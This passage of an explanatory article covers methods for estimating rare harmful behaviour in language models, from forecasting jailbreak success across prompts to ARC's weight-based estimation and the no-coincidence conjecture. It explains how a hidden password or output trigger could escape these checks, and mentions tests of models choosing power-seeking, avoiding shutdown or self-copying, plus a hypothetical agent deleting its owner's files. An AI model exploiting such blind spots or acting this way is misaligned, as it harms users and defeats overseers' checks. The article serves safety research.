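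Jones and colleagues tested the law on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them. For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, another model wrote 100,000 prompts asking for instructions to make it. The team used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 new prompts. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful answer per substance.

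The forecasts were wrong by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The new method was within a factor of ten 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 prompts to 90,000. Its average error is surprisingly high given that accuracy. If the average and the 72% figure cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must be wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The new method underestimated the danger in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

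The method did better at estimating the fraction of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold, such as 50%, when hardly any of the tested prompts exceed it. Its average error was about 0.8 orders of magnitude, against 3.3 to 4.0 for the bell curve. The team also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 different sets of role instructions, such as for a medical or sales assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Estimates of the fraction of roles that would lead the model to choose the bad option were off by an average of 1.05 orders of magnitude. However, a multiple-choice answer may not match what a model would do in a real task.

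The two kinds of method could be combined. Jones and colleagues need an accurate elicitation probability for each of the worst prompts, and measuring these probabilities by repeated sampling takes a lot of computation. Splitting or importance sampling could estimate them instead, and the fitted law could then extend the results to more prompts.

### What each method would miss

| Method | Largest model in the results above | Rarest event checked | Saving over plain sampling |
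|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted ensemble (Liu and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 8B | About 10⁻⁵ on TinyStories, 2.5 × 10⁻³ on Llama | At most 2.2 times on the TinyStories opening above |
| Editing answers (Dorman and colleagues) | TinyStories-8M | No independent check in the far tail | No single figure |
| Retrained copy (Yang and colleagues) | Gemma-2 2.6B | About 10⁻⁹ | About 950 times for single tokens in 50-token answers, at most 35 for three |
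| Forecasting (Jones and colleagues) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Worst of 90,000 prompts | Forecasts for up to 900 times as many prompts as in the test |

So far, then, nobody has combined a full-size model, a complicated failure and a checked probability anywhere near one in a billion.

All four methods could miss a trigger that leaves no sign in the sampled behaviour. Suppose a model misbehaves only when the prompt contains a certain password. The first three methods estimate the risk for a given prompt, so they may correctly estimate a tiny risk for a prompt without the password. Forecasting covers many prompts, but if only one in a million contains the password, a test of 1,000 prompts would almost certainly include none of these. The ten highest scores would then all come from prompts that are risky for other reasons, and the line fitted to them would not reflect the risk from the password.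 Jones and colleagues also assume that the test prompts come from the same distribution as later ones, and they didn't test what happens when users change their behaviour.

The trigger could also be in the model's own output. For example, an AI agent might delete its owner's files only after its working notes happen to include a particular unlikely string. This is a rare continuation of a fixed prompt, so the first three methods should in principle count it. But the weighted ensemble would copy the right notes only if the activations or the classifier distinguished them. Editing answers has a similar problem, because a rewrite that contains half the string is no closer to a bad score.

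A retrained copy could be the most misleading. Training might teach the copy to delete files without the string, which the original model almost never does. Nearly every sample would then show a deletion, and the weights might look stable, but the estimate would leave out deletions with the string, which are the ones that matter. Yang and colleagues warn that stable weights on the sampled answers can't rule out a route that the samples missed.

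## Can reading the weights beat running the network?

Even if no method based on running a model can find a hidden trigger, the trigger's cause is still somewhere in the weights. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to exploit this, and in 2025 it proposed a conjecture that researchers can test on one kind of network at a time. The conjecture, which ARC calls the matching sampling principle (MSP), is that, given a suitable explanation, a program can estimate a network's average output from its weights at least as accurately as sampling can with the same amount of compute.

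### What the principle requires

If a tester estimates a network's mean output by averaging its outputs on N random inputs, the expected squared error is the variance of the output divided by N. If N = 1/ε², this equals ε² times the variance. With ε = 0.01, the tester runs the network 10,000 times. If the outputs have a standard deviation of 1, the estimate is typically off by about 0.01.

The MSP concerns a network M with weights θ, whose input has two random parts, a context c and a remainder x. For a given c, the task is to estimate the average output over x. According to the MSP, every architecture M has an estimator G that can do this for any weights θ, as long as G also receives the right advice π. The advice may be at most a constant multiple of the size of θ. For every ε > 0, the following must then hold:

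1. G takes at most a constant multiple of the time needed for 1/ε² runs of the network.
2. E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² × E_c[Var_x(M_θ(c, x))].
3. G is mechanistic.

The inequality means that G's squared error, averaged over random contexts, is no larger than sampling's. The advice is the heuristic explanation, which can be as large and unreadable as the network because only G has to use it.

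The context is included so that the advice can't simply contain the average output, which G could copy without using any of the network's structure. A 100-bit context gives about 10³⁰ averages, one for each c. That is too many for advice of the permitted size to list, so the advice has to contain something that helps with most of them.

ARC asks for accuracy only on average over c, because accuracy for every c would be too much to expect. A context could be the code of a program that the network runs on x, and advice written before anyone has chosen the program can't explain how that program works.

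### What "mechanistic" means

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Roughly, a mechanistic estimator deduces the average from the network's structure, whereas sampling relies on untested inputs resembling the tested ones.

In ARC's example, a network takes n bits as input, and the advice supports an estimate of 0 and gives no other information. Suppose G runs the network on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. A sampling program would return 1, but a mechanistic estimator should return 100/2ⁿ, which is about 0.0001 when n = 20. The 100 checked inputs contribute 1 each, and the estimator has no structural reason to change its estimate for the others.

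If the network outputs 1 on every input, 0.0001 is far too low an estimate. ARC argues that such a network must have a short explanation of why it always outputs 1, so the error comes from the advice. G may run the network as often as its time allows, but it may not treat the results as representative.

ARC accepts this disadvantage because it expects reasoning about a network's structure to help in other cases, such as its example of a failure that requires three independent conditions.

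The argument for the MSP itself starts with a case where sampling seems to have the advantage. A circuit has 100 input bits, and a crude calculation gives an average output of 0.5, while the true average is 0.49. About 10,000 samples would reveal the gap. ARC argues that a gap too large to be chance must have a cause that the advice can describe. For example, several gates may share inputs, and the advice can then list the resulting correlations.

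Alternatively, the output may depend only on the first ten bits, and 49% of their 1,024 combinations may give 1 for no deeper reason. Given advice that the other 90 bits don't matter, G can run all 1,024 combinations and get the exact answer. If it has time for only 512, it can count the rest as half ones and half zeros. Its error is typically about 0.011, compared with 0.022 for 512 random samples.

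That improvement is modest, which is why ARC conjectures only matching sampling in the general case. The MSP doesn't guarantee more than this, but ARC hopes that an estimator that matches sampling everywhere would do far better on trained networks, because they have so much structure.

Even a match would be remarkable. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, give the example of two chess-playing networks. If the conjecture is right, and the training history is available, it should be possible to estimate how often one would beat the other without playing a game, by reasoning about the rules and the strengths of each network's strategy. (This is Wilson Wu, not the Gabriel Wu who worked with Hilton on rare tokens.)

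### Random half-spaces

The first case that the Alignment Research Center solved is a geometry problem with no trained weights, so it needs no advice. A vector v divides space into two halves, according to whether a point x has a positive or negative dot product with v. Choose k such vectors at random in n dimensions. What fraction of all directions lies on the positive side of every one? This is equivalent to asking how often a single layer of k ReLU neurons outputs nothing but zeros. (ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves positive ones alone.)

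Each half-space contains half of all directions, so presuming independence gives an estimate of 2⁻ᵏ for the fraction of directions that lie in all k. But if two of the vectors are 60 degrees apart, their half-spaces share a third of all directions rather than the quarter that independence implies. Random vectors in many dimensions are nearly at right angles, so the correction for each pair is small, but 20 vectors form 190 pairs and the corrections add up.

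ARC's algorithm builds up a formula for the shared region one vector at a time:

1. Start with the function that equals 1 everywhere.
2. Multiply it by a function that is 1 on the next half-space and 0 elsewhere.
3. Replace the product with the polynomial of low degree that fits it best.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the remaining vectors, then calculate the exact average of the final polynomial over all directions.

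The permitted degree d is the largest for which nᵈ is no more than 1/ε². In 1,000 dimensions, with compute equal to a million samples, d is 2. Fitting the polynomials by ordinary regression would take time proportional to 1/ε⁴, which is too slow to compete with sampling. ARC reduced this to roughly 1/ε² by writing the polynomials in terms of Hermite polynomials, a family designed for bell curves.

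Similar methods work for the fraction of assignments that satisfy a random logical formula and for the permanent of a random table of +1s and −1s. However, in 2025 ARC had no general solution for vectors that favour some directions over others, and none for vectors produced by a learning algorithm.

ARC also considered a stronger conjecture, that mechanistic estimators can always do slightly better than sampling rather than only match it. With N samples, the squared error of sampling is proportional to 1/N. Its "cumulative squared error", the sum of these errors over all N, is infinite because the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no finite sum. The conjecture was that some mechanistic estimator always keeps this sum finite, which amounts to a logarithmic speed-up over sampling.

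*On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, December 2026) presents estimators that achieve the speed-up for several problems, including random logical formulas. It also gives a counterexample to the general conjecture. An internal OpenAI model found and proved this counterexample during a collaboration between ARC and OpenAI. It does not refute the MSP, because an estimator can match sampling without beating it.

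### Following a distribution through the layers

ARC's most developed result concerns multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) with random weights. The method, cumulant propagation, tracks relations among three or more activations as well as means and covariances. A small example shows how it works and where its errors come from.

Let x₁ and x₂ be independent inputs that follow a standard bell curve, with mean 0 and variance 1. A neuron first computes

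z = 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂.

Its mean is 0 and its variance is 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. The neuron then outputs a = ReLU(z). For a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the average output is

E[ReLU(z)] = μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ),

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point and Φ is the share of the curve to the left of it. With μ = 0 and σ = 1, this gives 0.399. The average of a² is 0.5, because ReLU keeps exactly half of the curve, so the variance of a is 0.5 − 0.399² = 0.341. Both results are exact, and nobody has run the neuron on a single input.

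A second neuron computes b = ReLU(x₁). Before the ReLUs, the covariance between the two neurons is 0.6. A ReLU has slope 1 for positive inputs and slope 0 for negative ones, which are equally likely here, so its average slope is 0.5. The simplest estimate of the covariance between a and b multiplies 0.6 by both average slopes, giving 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.15. The true value is 0.180. The next term in the series adds 0.029, which brings the estimate to 0.179.

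In a wide network with random weights, two neurons are usually much less correlated than this. Their typical covariance is on the order of 1/√n for n neurons per layer, or about 1/16 when n is 256. At that covariance, the term that the simple estimate leaves out is 2% as large as the term it includes.

Next, suppose a neuron in the second layer computes w = ReLU(a − b). The mean of a − b is 0, and its estimated variance is 0.341 + 0.341 − 2 × 0.15 = 0.382. If a − b followed a bell curve, the average of w would be 0.247. The true average is 0.178. The estimate is poor because the distribution of a − b is far from a bell curve. Both first-layer neurons are off about 35% of the time, and a − b is then exactly 0.

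Width also helps here, because when a neuron adds up hundreds of such values with random weights, the distribution of the total is close to a bell curve, by the central limit theorem. All cumulants beyond the second are zero for a bell curve, so these higher cumulants describe the remaining difference. The third cumulant of a single quantity is the average cube of its deviation from the mean, which measures how lopsided the distribution is. For three quantities, it is the average product of their deviations.

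The full algorithm chooses a maximum order K and tracks cumulants up to that order:

1. Start with the inputs, which have mean 0, variance 1 and no other cumulants.
2. At each weight matrix, transform the cumulants. The rule is exact, but the higher orders take more computation.
3. At each ReLU, calculate the new cumulants from the old ones with a series like the one above, cut off after a few terms.
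4. After the last layer, return the estimated mean.

Cutting off the series works for relations between different neurons, which shrink as the network gets wider. It fails for a neuron's relation to itself, because a neuron's variance stays about the same size at any width. Wu and colleagues therefore separately calculate terms in which the same neuron appears more than once, using powers of the activation. When K is odd, they also track one number that summarises part of the next order, which for K = 1 is the average variance. When the team removed these corrections, the error stopped falling as the network got wider, and the method no longer matched sampling in the limit.

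### A theorem about wide random networks

For a network with n neurons in each layer, one run takes about n² operations per layer. Sampling therefore needs time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a squared error of about ε². Wu and colleagues prove that a version of cumulant propagation reaches the same error in time proportional to n/ε². Ignoring constant factors, that would make it n times faster, or 1,000 times faster for a network 1,000 neurons wide.

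The improvement comes from storing the cumulants more compactly. A full table of third-order cumulants has n³ entries, one for every choice of three neurons. The team found a way to represent it with about n² numbers and keep it in that form through every layer. Without this compact form, the algorithm is only guaranteed to match sampling.

The theorem has several conditions:

- The number of layers stays fixed while the width grows without limit.
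- The weights are independent random draws from a bell curve, as in a network before training.
- The inputs are independent draws from a standard bell curve.
- The nonlinear function is a polynomial. The team used ReLU in its experiments but has not proved the theorem for it.
- The target ε² is at most of order 1/n², but no smaller than some fixed power of 1/n.

The error bound is an average over random networks, so the error could still be large on a few of them. But the algorithm uses one particular network's weights to estimate that network's output. Much of the earlier theory on wide networks dealt with the average over all possible random weights, which wouldn't help in examining a given model.

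Wu and colleagues tested their algorithms on ReLU networks up to 256 neurons wide with 2 to 12 hidden layers. They estimated the true averages from 2³⁴ (about 17 billion) random inputs per network, and repeated each test with five sets of random weights. With four hidden layers at width 256, their best algorithms beat sampling across seven orders of magnitude of computation, and in some cases reached the same error with less than a hundredth of the operations.

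The advantage over sampling shrinks as networks get deeper. It was around a factor of 1,000 with two hidden layers and between 10 and 100 with four. With eight, the method did worse than sampling once K reached 4. Tracking more cumulants can increase the error in narrow or deep networks. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error grows in proportion to (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers, and their measurements roughly fit this. If the conjecture holds, doubling the depth would multiply the squared error by eight at K = 3, whereas the error of sampling doesn't grow with depth.

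Quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which spreads the inputs more evenly than random sampling does, closed only a little of the gap. It improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of 1 to 10. Results with the activation functions GELU and tanh were similar to those with ReLU.

Using fewer operations doesn't yet make cumulant propagation consistently faster than sampling. The team's Python code spends most of its running time on a small fraction of the operations, which it carries out inefficiently. The published counts also leave out redundant work the code does on symmetric tables. On modern graphics processors, cumulant propagation was still faster than sampling for networks with two hidden layers, but *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), reports that it is often slower overall. Better code could fix this. Depth is the more basic problem, and ARC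 has not found a mechanistic method that matches sampling when depth grows along with width.

### Rare outputs of random networks

The same method can estimate small probabilities. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a function that returns 1 if its input is above 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability that this input exceeds 3. The networks were again 256 wide with four hidden layers, including the threshold layer. Cumulant propagation with K = 3 used about as many operations as 5,695 runs of the network.

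Sampling is useless for events much rarer than one in 5,695. Cumulant propagation had a relative error of under 30% at probabilities 100 times lower, or about two in a million. It remained the best of the methods tested down to about two in 100 million. Below that, none of them did much better than always guessing zero.

Comparison with the second-best method explains much of the result. That method measured the mean, variance and third cumulant of the final values on 5,695 random inputs, then used the same formula for the last step. It was more accurate than fitting a bell curve, which ignores the third cumulant, but less accurate than working out all three from the weights.

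The chance that a quantity lies more than four standard deviations above its mean is about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ if the quantity follows a bell curve. A third cumulant of only 0.1, in units where the standard deviation is 1, roughly doubles that chance. With 5,695 samples, a tester can measure the cumulant only to within about 0.03, and an error of that size changes the estimate by about a third of the bell-curve value. Calculating the cumulant from the weights avoids this sampling error. The fourth and higher cumulants matter more as the threshold moves further out, which is presumably why the method eventually fails.

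These results are better evidence for ARC's approach than Wu and Hilton's experiment with activation extrapolation, because cumulant propagation does follow the distribution through every layer. But they come from an easier problem, in which the event is a single number passing a threshold in an untrained network. There is no reason to expect such a network to contain a password or any other hidden condition.

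### Training on an estimate

Because cumulant propagation is an ordinary calculation from the weights, a program can also work out how a small change in each weight would change the estimate. Developers could therefore train a network to reduce its estimated loss without showing it any examples. Wu and colleagues tried this with distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher network, and they call their version mechanistic distillation.

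The teacher was a random network 16 neurons wide and the student was 8 wide, each with four hidden layers. The team treated the two as a single network that receives the same input twice, then propagated means and covariances through it. For a teacher output A and a student output B, the loss follows from

E[(A − B)²] = (E[A] − E[B])² + Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B).

After 256 training steps, the student imitated the teacher to some extent, but slightly less well than a student trained in the ordinary way with a similar amount of computation. One possible reason is that cumulant propagation has good guarantees only for random weights, and the student's weights stop being random as it learns. Another difference is that ordinary training uses a fresh random sample at each step, so its errors tend to cancel out over many steps. A mechanistic estimate has no random noise, but any bias in it may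 repeatedly push the weights in the same wrong direction.

### An open contest

In June 2026, the Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* invited outsiders to improve on these algorithms. ARC runs the contest with AIcrowd, a company that hosts machine-learning competitions. Entrants receive the weights of random ReLU networks and must estimate the average activations within a fixed number of operations. According to AIcrowd's *Townhall Summary & Recording*, only the squared error on the final layer counts, entrants may use language models, and prizewinners must release their code under an open-source licence.

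Phase 1 used networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best methods in that phase tended to be variations of sampling. This result is unwelcome for ARC, but its theory predicts larger errors at this depth. If the error grows as (L/n)ᴷ, it should be about 500 times larger at K = 3 than in the four-layer networks where cumulant propagation did so well.

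*A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026) is an unofficial survey of participants' write-ups, made with the help of a language model and based on public leaderboard scores. Many leading entries ran the network on a fixed set of inputs, chosen so that their directions cover the sphere very evenly. One of these, described in *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026), scored 4.2 times better than a plain sampling reference. Other entries added shortcuts that depend on the weights, such as skipping neurons that hardly ever fire.

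A team called Puffi entered both kinds of method, which makes for a useful comparison (lower scores are better):

| Method | Score in Phase 1 |
|---|---|
| Puffi's evenly spread inputs, with corrections | 9.1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| skye_nygaard's evenly spread inputs | 1.55 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Plain sampling reference | 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Puffi's improved cumulant method | 1.65 × 10⁻⁶ |

Puffi's cumulant method compresses the fourth-order cumulants into a few numbers per layer. On the team's test networks, it had 77% less squared error than the K = 3 method of Wu and colleagues, but scored about 18 times worse than the team's other entry. The best of the four entries ran the network on samples and used knowledge of the weights to improve the result. It corrected its final averages with a cumulant-style estimate of the first nine layers, which reduced its error by about 18%.

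Another participant, trim_qewas, tested where the cumulant methods lose accuracy. A program that assumed bell curves but was given the true means and covariances at every layer scored 5.5 × 10⁻⁸, better than any score in the table. This suggests that each step is fairly accurate and that most of the inaccuracy comes from errors that build up over 32 layers.

Phase 2 has a deadline of 17 October 2026 and $100,000 in prizes. AIcrowd changed the networks to 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep, explicitly to make cumulant methods more competitive. The ratio of depth to width is now 1/64, the same as in the four-layer networks where those methods won. The compute budget equals about 65,000 runs of the network. By Wu and colleagues' operation counts, their K = 3 method would need roughly four times that much, so entrants can't submit it unchanged.

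In Phase 2, AIcrowd also closed a loophole by requiring all calculation to go through the official operation counter. In Phase 1, entrants could do calculations outside the counter, and these were counted according to the time they took. When Phase 2 opened, AIcrowd was still re-evaluating the Phase 1 entries on networks that participants had not seen.

If cumulant methods win Phase 2, that would show they can handle moderate depth when the network is wide enough. Another win for sampling would be evidence against the current algorithms more than against the MSP, which allows for estimators nobody has invented yet. AIcrowd describes random networks as a starting point and trained networks as the goal.

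### Networks that have learned something

Random weights are convenient because they keep complicated relations between neurons small, but training can make those relations large. Suppose the five-way relations among certain neurons are weak and vary from group to group. Random weights in the next layer would mostly average them out. But if using these relations lowers the loss, training can adjust the weights until the weak contributions add up. A method that tracks cumulants only up to the third order would then miss what the network has learned. The Alignment Research Center expects to need advice that identifies which higher-order relations to track, and hopes to update it at each step of training.

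The Alignment Research Center's main attempt so far concerns a network with one very wide hidden layer, where the first layer of weights is random and only the second is trained. Before the final nonlinear step, the output is approximately a polynomial in the inputs. The center found that it could write the cumulants of this polynomial as an infinite sum built from the polynomial's coefficients. The coefficients serve as the advice, and fit within the permitted size as long as 1/ε² is smaller than the number of hidden neurons.

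The remaining problem is approximating the infinite sum. If the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, there is enough time to do this by brute force. If the hidden layer is large but not enormous, ARC needs a quick way to recognise negligible terms. In 2025 ARC reported substantial progress but no complete solution. A complete solution would still not cover networks in which both layers are trained.

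The general problem is hard even for small trained networks. *AlgZoo*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 weights, trained on simple tasks. The family ARC has studied most is trained to find the position of the second-largest number in a list. These recurrent networks read one number at a time and update a set of hidden values using the same weights at every step.

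The smallest one that ARC discusses has ten weights and two hidden values, and reads two numbers, x₀ and x₁. The second-largest is then just the smaller. ARC's analysis led to a perfect version built by hand, whose hidden values end up as

ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and ReLU(x₀ − x₁).

If the numbers are 3 and 5, these are 2 and 0. The network scores the first position as 2 − 0 = 2 and the second as 0 − 2 = −2, so it correctly picks the first. If the numbers are 5 and 3, the scores swap.

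The trained version does nearly the same thing. In the regions where it can go wrong, it compares a₀x₀ with a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ differ by about one part in 2,048, so it makes mistakes only when the two numbers are almost equal. Simple geometry gives an error rate of about 1 in 2π × 2,048, or 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate. This calculation takes a handful of operations, while sampling would need tens of thousands of runs. ARC considers this network fully understood, by both surprise accounting and accuracy.

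The next network has 32 weights, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. Even at this size, the same kind of analysis involves too many separate cases. ARC roughly matched the efficiency of sampling by using approximate symmetries to treat several cases at once.

The next network has 432 weights. It reads ten numbers into 16 hidden values and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC has worked out what some of its neurons do. One holds approximately the largest number before the latest one. Another holds the amount by which the latest number raises that maximum. After the network has read 3 and 7, these two neurons hold about 3 and 4. If the next number is 5, they change to about 7 and 0. Other neurons compare the latest number with the maximum of various subsets of the earlier ones.

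These are useful because removing the largest number from a list lowers its maximum to the second-largest, while removing any other number leaves the maximum unchanged. ARC used this idea to build by hand a network with 22 hidden neurons that is right 99% of the time. But the trained network has only 16 hidden neurons. ARC has not explained 11 of them, most of which are densely connected, and its descriptions of the other five are approximate. It also has not worked out how the small errors in those descriptions affect the final answer, so it can't use its partial understanding to produce a competitive estimate of the 95.3%.

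Sampling has no such difficulty. One run of this network takes fewer than 3,000 multiplications, and 10,000 runs measure its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. ARC has challenged other researchers to match that performance from the weights. They must do so on average over copies of the network with some random noise added, so that nobody can succeed by a lucky guess. ARC would consider success a "major research breakthrough".

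## Can explanations of a trained network be found and checked?

ARC still can't explain 11 of the 16 hidden neurons in its 432-weight network. Perhaps nobody has found the right idea yet, or finding an explanation might take far more work than training the network did. There might also be no explanation of the network's 95.3% accuracy that is shorter than a list of its answers. If someone did find an explanation, other people would need a way to tell whether to trust it.

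### Does every surprising fact have a reason?

The mathematician Timothy Gowers asked why mathematicians believe some unproved statements, such as the claim that each digit makes up a tenth of the decimal expansion of π. He proposed the no-coincidence principle: "If an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics ..." If 11% of the digits were 3s, there would have to be a reason, and mathematicians see no sign of one.

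The reason can be a heuristic argument rather than a proof. For example, primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 are, in a certain sense, more common than primes that leave a remainder of 1. Mathematicians can explain why heuristically, but they can prove the pattern only by assuming strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) applies the principle to neural networks. A network with random weights almost never does well at a task, so when a trained network does, something about its weights should explain why. People have different intuitions about this, and the principle is too vague to argue about easily. Eric Neyman therefore stated a precise version in ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025).

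His version concerns reversible circuits, in which every gate turns different inputs into different outputs, so that anyone can run the circuit backwards. Let C be a reversible circuit that takes in 3n bits and returns 3n bits. C has property P if no input that ends in n zeros gives an output that ends in n zeros. The computational no-coincidence conjecture states that there is an algorithm V that receives C and an advice string π, runs in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of its input), and meets two conditions:

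- For every C with property P, there is a π of length polynomial in the size of C such that V(C, π) = 1.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits C, no such π exists.

Property P is the outrageous coincidence. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros. If a random circuit behaves like a random shuffling of all the possible strings, as researchers conjecture, each of these inputs has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of giving an output that ends in n zeros. The chance that none of them does is about

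(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ).

When n = 20, about a trillion inputs end in 20 zeros, and about a million of them should give outputs that also end in 20 zeros. The chance that none does is about 1 in 10^455,000. There are fewer than 10^70,000 different circuits of the kind ARC suggests, with n² layers of n random gates, at this size, so chance alone shouldn't produce even one with property P.

Yet some circuits do have property P. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns an input ending in zeros into an output ending in ones, and the advice only needs to contain this fact. The conjecture is that every circuit with property P has some structure that a short piece of advice can describe.

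V doesn't have to prove that C has property P. If the second condition applied to 100% of random circuits instead of 99%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which would mean that whenever a logic puzzle has no solution, there is a short proof of this. Most complexity theorists, and ARC, think that NP = coNP is false. The weaker condition lets V accept any circuit with structure that might plausibly lead to property P. For example, suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits alone and thoroughly scrambles the other 2n. Only 2ⁿ cases then matter, each with a 2⁻ⁿ chance of ending in zeros, so there is about a 37% chance that none does and the circuit has property P. If the advice identifies the untouched bits, V has to accept all such circuits, although most of them don't have the property.

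Neyman chose this odd property after simpler versions failed. ARC first considered circuits that output 1 on every input, but V could check that without advice by running the circuit on a few random inputs. Some natural kinds of random circuit also nearly always give a constant output, so there would be no coincidence to explain. Running the circuit on random inputs doesn't help V check property P when n is large, because even an ordinary random circuit rarely gives an output ending in n zeros. At n = 100, it does so on only one input in 2¹⁰⁰.

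### Evidence for and against the conjecture

The evidence in favour is mostly indirect. Neyman reports that when ARC picked small circuits with property P at random, it was obvious at a glance why they had it. This may not be true of large circuits.

ARC also proved a similar principle for a simpler problem, counting triangles in a random graph (a set of points joined by lines). If the graph has far more triangles than chance could produce, a short piece of advice lets a fast algorithm recognise this. Other researchers extended the result to polygons and to permanents. However, in the discussion of *A computational no-coincidence principle*, ARC calls the reason the principle holds for triangles relatively uninteresting, because the setting isn't rich enough.

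Many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false, according to the same discussion. One commenter pointed out that some true statements have only astronomically long proofs. ARC replied that a heuristic argument can be much shorter than a proof. The commenter answered that any formal system of heuristic arguments would also have blind spots, and that most mathematical facts can be explained only by checking them, like the fact that a simple program happens to stop after exactly 100 steps.

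Hilton answered that such facts aren't outrageous enough to need a reason. Ten bits can specify any one of 1,024 statements, and if each has a 1% chance of being true, about ten will be true by luck. The principle applies only when coincidences are much more common than luck would produce among that many candidates. This is a good answer for property P, which is so unlikely that we would expect almost no circuits to have it by luck, but it doesn't show that the structure behind such a coincidence always has a short description.

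David Matolcsi's *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025) gives a case that worries him more. A Hadamard matrix is a square table of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. The Hadamard conjecture is that one exists for every size divisible by 4. Presuming independence gives the wrong answer even for small tables. Two random rows of 20 entries agree in exactly ten positions about 18% of the time, and 20 rows form 190 pairs. Multiplying the 190 probabilities together, and then by the number of possible tables, 2⁴⁰⁰, gives an expected 10⁻²³ Hadamard matrices of size 20, although mathematicians have constructed several.

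The constructions explain those cases, but nobody has found a simple argument that covers every multiple of 4, and mathematicians overwhelmingly expect the Hadamard conjecture to be true. Matolcsi says this more or less commits ARC to believing that the conjecture is false or that everyone has missed a simple explanation, which he calls an awkward belief to base a safety plan on.

Later work has extended the circuit conjecture without settling it. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* shows that, under a plausible extra assumption, the conjecture implies much stronger versions of itself. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) proposes a version for neural networks. Using an approximation for wide networks, it finds that networks with random weights behave like random functions if the activation function is nonlinear and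 averages zero on bell-curve inputs. Ordinary ReLU doesn't meet this condition because it averages 0.399. The networks may also have to be exponentially wide, and the paper takes no position on whether its conjecture is true. A sceptical note on a personal website, *refuting NCP*, suggests that the no-coincidence principle should hold for roughly compressible systems but not in general.

The question may never be settled by proof. ARC thinks the circuit conjecture, if true, probably can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because they can't rule out that some circuit has property P by pure luck. A counterexample would also be hard to establish. To show that a family of circuits has property P but no short advice, someone would have to prove that every circuit in the family has the property, and that proof could serve as the advice. An indirect disproof is still possible,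 and ARC says it might lose faith that neural networks are explainable and change direction if someone found one.

### Building the explanation during training

The matching sampling principle is only a claim that suitable advice exists. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) argues in one post that finding an explanation becomes a well-posed search problem once "explanation" has a formal definition. That search could still take too long to be practical. In *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, ARC said its plan was most likely to fail at finding explanations, because it had no simple intuitive reason to think the search was feasible.

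ARC's current answer is a version of the principle that it calls "train and explain". Let T be a training algorithm that turns a random seed s into weights T(s). The seed fixes everything random about the run, such as the starting weights and the choice of examples. For every T, there should be an explaining algorithm E that turns the same seed into advice E(s) and takes at most a constant multiple of T's time. The estimator G then has to satisfy

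E_{c,s}[(G(T(s), E(s), c, ε) − E_x[M_{T(s)}(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² × E_{c,s}[Var_x(M_{T(s)}(c, x))].

This is the same condition as before, except that the average now covers training runs as well as contexts, so E may fail on an occasional run. Since E has the seed, it can follow the whole run and add to the advice whenever training adds structure to the weights. If E takes as long as T, training and explaining a model takes twice as much compute as training it alone. The Alignment Research Center considers this extra compute small compared with the benefit of avoiding a catastrophe.

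It is less clear what E should write down. ARC's best guess is a compressed description of the weights. Suppose training has turned a layer's million weights into 1,000 copies of one block of 1,000 weights. An estimator that treats the blocks as unrelated will predict that their errors mostly cancel. If each copy contributes an error of +1 or −1, it will predict a total error of about 32 in size, but identical copies have identical errors, which add up to 1,000 in size. The description "repeat this block 1,000 times" corrects the mistake, and the estimator can then treat the 1,000 weights in the block as random.

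ARC hopes to do this in general. Researchers would first find an estimator that needs no advice and works for any weights that cannot be compressed much. For a structured network, the advice would be a short program that quickly rebuilds the weights, and the estimator would analyse that program instead of the weights. This would work only if any structure that could mislead an estimator also makes the weights compressible. ARC has not established this, and is unsure whether E could find the compressed description in the time available.

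The shortest description isn't always useful. Mike Winer of ARC gives the example of AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself. The rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed completely describe its weights, but rebuilding the weights from them means repeating the training. Winer suggests that the advice might instead be a series of programs, each longer than the one before but faster to run. He admits that these ideas are half-baked, that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type, and that continued failure would be a "huge red flag".

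### Matolcsi's objections to the search

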